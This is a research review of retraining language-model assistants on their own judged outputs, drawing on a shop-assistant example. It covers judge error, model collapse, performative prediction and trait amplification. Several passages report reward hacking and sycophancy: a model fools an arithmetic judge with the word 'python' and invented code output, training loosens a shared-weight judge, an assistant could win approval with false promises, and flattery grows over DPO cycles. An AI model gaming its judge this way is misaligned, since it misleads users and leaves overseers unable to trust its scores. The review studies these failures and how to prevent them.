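Kongsilp's main claim is that runs end badly when failures get into the training examples. Across the 97 two-week WebShop runs that learned from at least one attempt, the share of failures among the examples had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. A value of −1 would mean that runs with a larger share of failures always had lower final scores.

That correlation overstates the effect of bad examples. A collapsed model produces only failures, so every attempt its judge accepts is a failure, and the low score is partly a cause of the high share of failures among accepted examples. Much of the correlation also comes from pooling runs with different judges. It weakens to −0.61 without the true-outcome runs, and among self-judging runs alone, the share of failures hardly separates good runs from bad ones.

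The first night offers a cleaner comparison because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs with a feedback reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one that never learned anything ended at 6. This is much better evidence that a bad example can ruin a run, but the runs were not randomised and also differed in the version of the reader, the simulated user and the training settings. Adding one failed attempt to the first night's examples in randomly chosen runs would test this properly and take few resources.

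### Do other studies agree?

Other work finds that self-judging fails in the long run. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for agreeing with its own most common answer to each mathematics problem. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the hardest training set, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, as the model learned to give nearly the same answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two rewards of this kind. Both eventually failed in every model tested except one specialised in mathematics, which collapsed with one of them.

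If the component and its judge share weights, training can also raise the reward just by making the judge more lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model trained with shared weights and no safeguards lost about 19 points on an instruction-following test in 400 steps.

Training on true outcomes has worked well elsewhere too. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Gelberg and colleagues (2025) retrained a 4-billion-parameter model five times on its own solutions to planning puzzles, which a program had checked. The model came to solve roughly three times as many puzzles in two puzzle types and five times as many in the third, though it was tested on the same puzzles it had practised on. They kept valid solutions from every earlier round, which also protects against the scarcity in Kongsilp's runs.

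When successes are scarce, another remedy is to repair failures. In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model correct each day's attempts, then replayed the corrected steps in the simulated environment and kept only those that passed its checks. After three nights of this and further reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter assistant scored 40.8, compared with 21.8 for the best alternative. Three nights are too few to show a decline like the one Kongsilp saw after day 14.

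In the strongest counterexample, *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers described abstract shapes for a model to select. After each round, a frozen copy of the original model read the workers' replies and marked each selection as good or bad. Over six rounds the success rate rose from 31% to 82%, while the original model, tested again at the end, reached 33%. A looser judge that accepted more examples, with slightly more mistakes, gave better results than a stricter one.

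The apparent contradiction with the case for abstaining comes from very different conditions. The workers could see what the model had selected, and at least 90% of what the reader accepted had not disappointed them. Each round also brought about 2,400 turns of conversation, so a few wrong examples had little effect. Quantity matters more than precision once precision is high and the batch is large. On Kongsilp's first nights, the readers accepted at most six attempts, and one mistake could make up most of the training data.

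Wrong acceptances can also be nearly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model with reinforcement learning, once with weak tests that accepted some wrong programs and once with much more thorough tests. After 400 steps, the model trained with the thorough tests was only 0.2 points better on new tasks. Before this training, the model already made the errors that the weak tests missed, and training didn't make them more common.

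Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that the share of wrong verdicts matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them, which may explain these conflicting results. Reversing the verdicts on a random 40% of mathematics questions lowered one model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a judge accept any arithmetic answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write code with invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct judge. Such errors could ruin training even if they were rare at first. Wrong verdicts on polite give-ups are errors of this kind, because a model that buys nothing gets more of them.

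*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a simple condition for random errors in reinforcement learning:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Training improves the model when J is positive and makes it worse when J is negative. With a positive J, the judge's errors mostly slow the improvement. The shop's reviewers accept 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so their J is 0.55. The feedback reader's J was 0.44 on retail conversations but −0.24 on airline ones. Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on accepted answers changes the weights in the same direction as a basic form of reinforcement learning, so the sign of J should be a useful guide for Kongsilp's loop as well. However, a positive J doesn't guarantee improvement, because J can change as the model learns what its judge rewards.

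Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found that a loop can fail even when most of its training examples are probably correct. A judge checked a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics problems, and the model was trained on a stronger model's solutions to the problems the judge marked wrong. The true error rate of the answers delivered to users swung between 14% and 32%, while a version without training stayed near 13%. The judge's estimate of the error rate was about 3% throughout. The researchers blame training on only the hardest problems, in another model's style, which broke the format of the answers. The result comes from a single run, but it is one more reason to train on ordinary right answers as well as corrections.

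In the same study, the judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, whose mistakes were more convincing. An operator should therefore measure its judge's catch rate again after a large improvement in the model, not only after a decline.

### When to skip a cycle

Kongsilp's models usually retrained every night, even when the judge had accepted few attempts. Suppose a tenth of accepted examples are wrong, independently of one another, and each cycle trains on three new ones. The chance that most of the three are wrong is 2.8% on any one night, but the chance of this happening at least once in 50 nights is 76%. Replaying older examples reduces the damage, except on the first nights, when there are none to replay. A single cycle that used all 150 examples would have practically no chance of training on mostly wrong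 ones.

Requiring a minimum number of examples is not enough, since two of Kongsilp's five runs collapsed despite waiting for five examples. Judges also tend to repeat the same mistake, so even a large batch can be full of wrong answers that customers thanked the assistant for. Before starting a cycle, the shop should have reviewers check a random 100 of the accepted examples against the returns page. If they find no errors, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the accepted examples are wrong. At a minute per example, the check costs about €33. The shop should also check that the examples cover its main topics and don't come mostly from questions the assistant already answers well.

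A release gate would have prevented the worst results. The three collapses Kongsilp reported with version 2 were visible in the test scores the next morning, and returning to the previous adapter would have lost one night's learning. Pioneer Agent keeps its previous version in such cases, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to stop training when performance peaks. The slow decline of about one point a day would show up only in a comparison with a much older version.

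Delaying a doubtful cycle usually costs little. If the decline is steady, waiting 60 days instead of 50 so that reviewers can check the examples would cost the shop about €2 more a day.

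## Whether repeated retraining settles, fades or amplifies

Each release of the invented shop's assistant would change the training data for the next, even if the shop's judge never made a mistake. The assistant writes all the answers in the log, so the next version learns its phrasing and habits. It also affects what customers do. If it keeps asking where they bought an item, regular customers will start to mention the branch in their first message. If it handles gift cards badly, customers who have them may phone the shop instead, and their questions will disappear from the log.

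Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a navigation app recommends a clear road and drivers then fill it. In both cases, releasing the model changes the data. An operator who mistakes this change for drift with an outside cause will retrain, and releasing the retrained model changes the data again.

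### When retraining reaches a fixed point

In the model that Perdomo and colleagues use, each cycle picks whichever version has the lowest average loss on the data that the current version produces. A version is stable if this step returns the same version, so that retraining has nothing left to change. They prove that the cycles approach a single stable version if the model's influence is small enough:

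distance from the stable version after a cycle ≤ (ε · L / γ) · distance before it

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The cycles settle if ε < γ/L. Curvature matters because the loss is like a bowl with the best model at the bottom, and a change in the data moves the bottom of a shallow bowl much further than that of a steep one. If the factor in brackets is 0.5, ten cycles shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

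When the influence is stronger, repeated retraining may never settle. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and people react so that the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on the latest outcomes then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Outcomes also jump at a threshold in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

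The predictions in the example settle if each new version is trained on the outcomes from all earlier versions instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, the predictions are then 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching one half. Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result that assumes nothing about how people respond. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, a random mixture of all its versions is stable. To use this result directly, the shop would have to keep every old version in service and assign each customer to one at random.

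Neither theorem guarantees much for a component that writes text. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to settle if any condition of the original theorem fails. One condition is that the loss curves upwards everywhere in the model's weights, which a language model's loss doesn't do. Farina and Perdomo's guarantees for common training methods cover only convex losses, which also excludes language models. Such a component may still settle in practice.

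A stable version isn't necessarily the best. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias moves towards the prediction. The model with the lowest error makes more extreme predictions than the stable one, because these bias the coin more and so make it easier to predict. A support assistant could similarly lower its error rate by discouraging customers from asking hard questions.

### Hardt's recursion

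Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong. The example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. It shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them longer. Hardt assumes that the outcome for a given video averages:

average outcome = αf* + βf(t)

f(t) is the current model's prediction, and f* is the part of the target that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. α and β are the strengths of the two influences. The next model minimises its squared error plus a penalty on large predictions, δf². For each video, the loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

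2(f − αf* − βf(t)) + 2δf = 0

Solving for f gives the next model:

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

Predictions stop changing when f(t+1) equals f(t), which happens at f = αf* / (1 + δ − β). Each cycle multiplies the distance from this point by β / (1 + δ), so the predictions settle if the absolute value of β is below 1 + δ.

Take α = 0.2 and β = 1.2, which means that the model's own influence is six times as strong as that of quality. Starting from a prediction of zero, the recursion gives:

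| Cycle | No penalty | δ = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.20 f* | 0.13 f* |
| 2 | 0.44 f* | 0.24 f* |
| 5 | 1.49 f* | 0.45 f* |
| 10 | 5.19 f* | 0.60 f* |
| 20 | 37.3 f* | 0.66 f* |

The penalty keeps the predictions from growing without limit, and they settle at (0.2 / 0.3) f*, or about 0.67 f*. This is a third below f*, but the predictions still rank the videos by quality, which is enough for choosing among them. The penalty also shrinks errors in the first version that are unrelated to quality. Only 11% of such an error would remain after ten cycles, whereas without the penalty it would grow by 20% a cycle.

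Without the penalty, the recursion still has a fixed point, at −f*. A model that started exactly there would stay there and rank the worst videos first.

An operator can estimate β from three consecutive versions. With the penalty, the first cycle changes the prediction by 0.133 f* and the second by 0.107 f*. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.8, and multiplying it by 1 + δ gives β = 1.2. This works only if nothing else changes in the meantime, which is rare in a shop. To check for other causes, the shop could keep a small random group of customers on an unchanged version. If their questions and ratings shift as much as everyone else's, the new releases probably didn't cause the shift.

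### What f* could be in a ratings log

In the shop's log, the best candidate for f* is a careful reviewer's verdict on whether the answer matches the returns page. Later outcomes, such as a branch refusing a refund, could also work. A thumbs-up combines such a signal with the model's influence on customers, who may rate short answers lower once they are used to long ones.

But f* is only the part of the target that doesn't depend on the model, and it may have nothing to do with accuracy. Customers would like a refund whichever version answers them, and because that preference is very stable, a model trained on their approval could settle on making false promises. Hardt's result is reassuring only when the operator has chosen a target whose stable part is worth learning.

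A real system also breaks several of Hardt's assumptions:

- The model predicts a number. This fits a reward model or a router better than a component that writes answers.
- Each cycle finds the exact minimum on unlimited data. The shop has 1,000 corrections and changes the weights only slightly. In Hardt's version with one example at a time, the predictions keep fluctuating around the fixed point unless the training steps shrink.
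- Every kind of input keeps appearing. Customers with gift cards who switch to the phone break this assumption.
- The outcome is a weighted sum of f* and the prediction. Hardt extends the result to some curved responses, but only with a loss chosen to match.

The recursion still settles if β differs between topics, as long as β stays below 1 + δ for every topic, but answers can be ranked wrongly. If β is 1.2 for coats and zero for gift cards, with α and δ as before, predictions settle at 0.67 f* for coats and 0.13 f* for gift cards, so a perfect gift-card answer would score lower than a coat answer a quarter as good.

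It also matters what the penalty pulls the model towards. Hardt's penalty pulls predictions towards zero, whereas many training methods penalise distance from the version that training started from. Hardt doesn't work through this case, but the same algebra gives:

f(t+1) = (αf* + (β + δ)f(t)) / (1 + δ)

With the same numbers, each cycle multiplies the distance by 1.7 / 1.5, or about 1.13, so the predictions still diverge, but more slowly. When β is above 1, no value of δ prevents this. A penalty on distance from one fixed original version would bring the factor back to 0.8.

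### Traits that fade, persist or grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a language model's traits grow when later models train on its outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They tested seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call bliss. They used a small set of examples to give the first model, or seed model, one of these traits. The seed model then answered new questions, the next model trained on those answers, and so on.

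After each cycle, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions for the trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above the seed model's.

In the main tests of supervised fine-tuning, each cycle retrained the original model on the previous model's answers. Traits mostly stayed level or faded. Superstitious optimism grew in runs with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The bliss trait held steady with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, 12 of 270 runs (4.4%) amplified the trait.

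Roe and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning settings that had shown growth, with new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs (25.3%) when they reused the original seed model, but in only one of 170 (0.6%) when they retrained the seed model as well. The second figure probably understates how often traits grow, because many of the retrained seed models hardly had the trait to begin with. Growth also varied a lot by trait. With the original seed model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs and superstitious optimism in none of 20. Where traits did grow, the answers usually became incoherent, and in one case turned into rows of lucky emojis.

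Preference training gave a different result. Each cycle used 40 to 160 pairs of answers, with the latest model's answer treated as the better one and the original model's as the worse. When DPO continued from the latest model, superstitious optimism and bliss grew under a wide range of settings. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. Most answers stayed coherent, though in some runs their sentences became much shorter.

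When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly didn't grow. They grew only with both a constant learning rate and a large training set, and stopped growing after the second cycle.

Continuing training from the last version is not enough by itself to amplify a trait. Supervised fine-tuning that continued from the last version amplified hopelessness in 16 of 30 repeats, no more often than when it restarted. Continued training on free-form documents produced no clear growth. DPO differs because it pushes the model away from worse answers as well as towards better ones, and these pushes add up when each cycle continues from the last version.

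The penalty for moving away from the frozen copy may matter too. In the continued runs, the frozen copy in the DPO loss was the latest version, so nothing pulled the model back to the original. In the restarted runs, it was the original model. This fits the algebra above, but Roe and colleagues changed the starting weights and the frozen copy together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

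No users took part in these tests, and the design assumes that people always prefer the latest version's answers to the original's. That assumption could fit a chatbot whose users keep rewarding warmth or agreement. It fits the shop less well if reviewers write the better answers, because the pressure to change fades once the assistant gives those answers itself. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another, and tracking traits that people rate highly but operators don't want, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

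### When filtered outputs improve the model

A model's own outputs can also improve its successors if something outside the model selects them. In the planning experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, a program selected the outputs, and the model went from solving 52 of 1,000 block-stacking puzzles to 154. Most of the gain came in the first three of the five cycles. Later versions also found longer solutions, up to about 35 steps compared with about 20 at the start.

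The filter, which kept only the shortest valid solution to each puzzle, accounted for much of this. When the researchers trained on every attempt at the block puzzles, right or wrong, the fifth version solved 79 after training on 4,017 attempts, while the filtered version solved 154 after training on only 356. Every version also started from the base model, so errors in one version's weights didn't carry over to the next. Corrêa and colleagues continued for up to ten cycles and saw no sign of decline, although the gains after the fifth were small.

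Human reviewers make mistakes, unlike a program that checks puzzles. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies imperfect judges in a simple regression model. Filtering helps at first, but in the long run the model converges to what the judge believes. If the judge is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter judge changes how fast the model converges, but not what it converges to. If the shop's reviewers work from an outdated returns page, stricter reviews will still teach the assistant the outdated rule.

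Sheen and Zhou (2026) prove in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that, with an exact judge, strict enough checking shrinks the original error by a constant factor each round when training updates all the parameters. When training updates only some of them, stricter checking can make the result worse, because fewer examples pass and errors in the frozen parameters affect which ones do. An adapter also leaves most weights frozen, so this may be a reason not to make checking as strict as possible, though the proof covers only linear models.

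### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated text tends to make models worse if the text is unfiltered and no original data is included. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Rare content disappears first. For example, if one in 1,000 generated texts mentions a certain fact, and the next model learns only from 1,000 such texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, later models cannot learn it.

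One experiment used a language model with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning on real text lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. Each later model was trained on text generated by the one before, and these models lost part of the gain. The loss was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. The original data may not explain all of that difference, because those models also made ten passes over the data instead of five.

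Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with keeping everything. For a linear model whose first version has an error of c, they give these results after n rounds:

replacing the data: error = c · n

keeping everything: error = c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65c

After ten rounds, the squared error is 10c if each round's data replace the previous round's, and 1.55c if the data accumulate, where c is the error added by the first round. When the data accumulate, the tenth round supplies only a tenth of the training set, so its noise shifts the model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

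In tests with small language models, loss also rose when generated stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Keeping the original data protected the models even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written it. With an image generator, keeping all the data only slowed the decline, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Keeping all the old data slows the correction of errors when fresh, correct data are also arriving. Hardt works this out for a language model with unlimited samples. If each training set is 10% fresh data and 90% text from the latest model, 35% of the model's original error remains after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. If each round instead adds the same mixture to a growing pool that started out as large as one round's addition, 81% remains after ten rounds and 70% after fifty, because the mistakes in old generated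 text stay in the training data. The shop should therefore keep its reviewers' corrections while they are still valid, but has little reason to keep old answers that nobody checked.

### Why these results are compatible

The experiments all train models on model outputs, but they differ in what each cycle adds from outside:

| What each cycle trains on | What comes from outside the model | Usual result |
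|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | Nothing | Quality falls and rare content disappears |
| Generated text and the original data | The original data | Quality stays level or falls slowly |
| The last model's answers, restarting each time | Nothing | Traits persist or fade |
| Pairs that favour the latest version, continuing from it | The same preference every time | Traits grow |
| The model's own solutions that pass a check | A verdict on each solution | Skill grows, then levels off |

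Fading traits and model collapse may be largely the same process. Imitation loses some of what it copies, which is harmful if that is rare knowledge but useful if it is an unwanted trait. A reliable check counters this loss by adding information about which outputs were right to the next model's training. A fixed preference for the latest version also adds outside information, but it keeps pushing the model in one direction however far it has already moved. When a model judges its own outputs, filtering can still fail because the filter lets through the model's own mistakes.

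The shop's cycle has elements of several of these. Customers bring new questions every day, so rare topics won't vanish from the log unless the customers who ask about them stop using the assistant. Reviewers' corrections pull the answers towards whatever the reviewers believe. The riskiest combination would be to take preference pairs from customers' choices and run DPO every month starting from the last version. If the shop does this, it could occasionally train a second version from the base model on all the data it has kept, and compare the two for length, flattery and hedging. A trait that is much stronger in the continued version has probably built up over the cycles.
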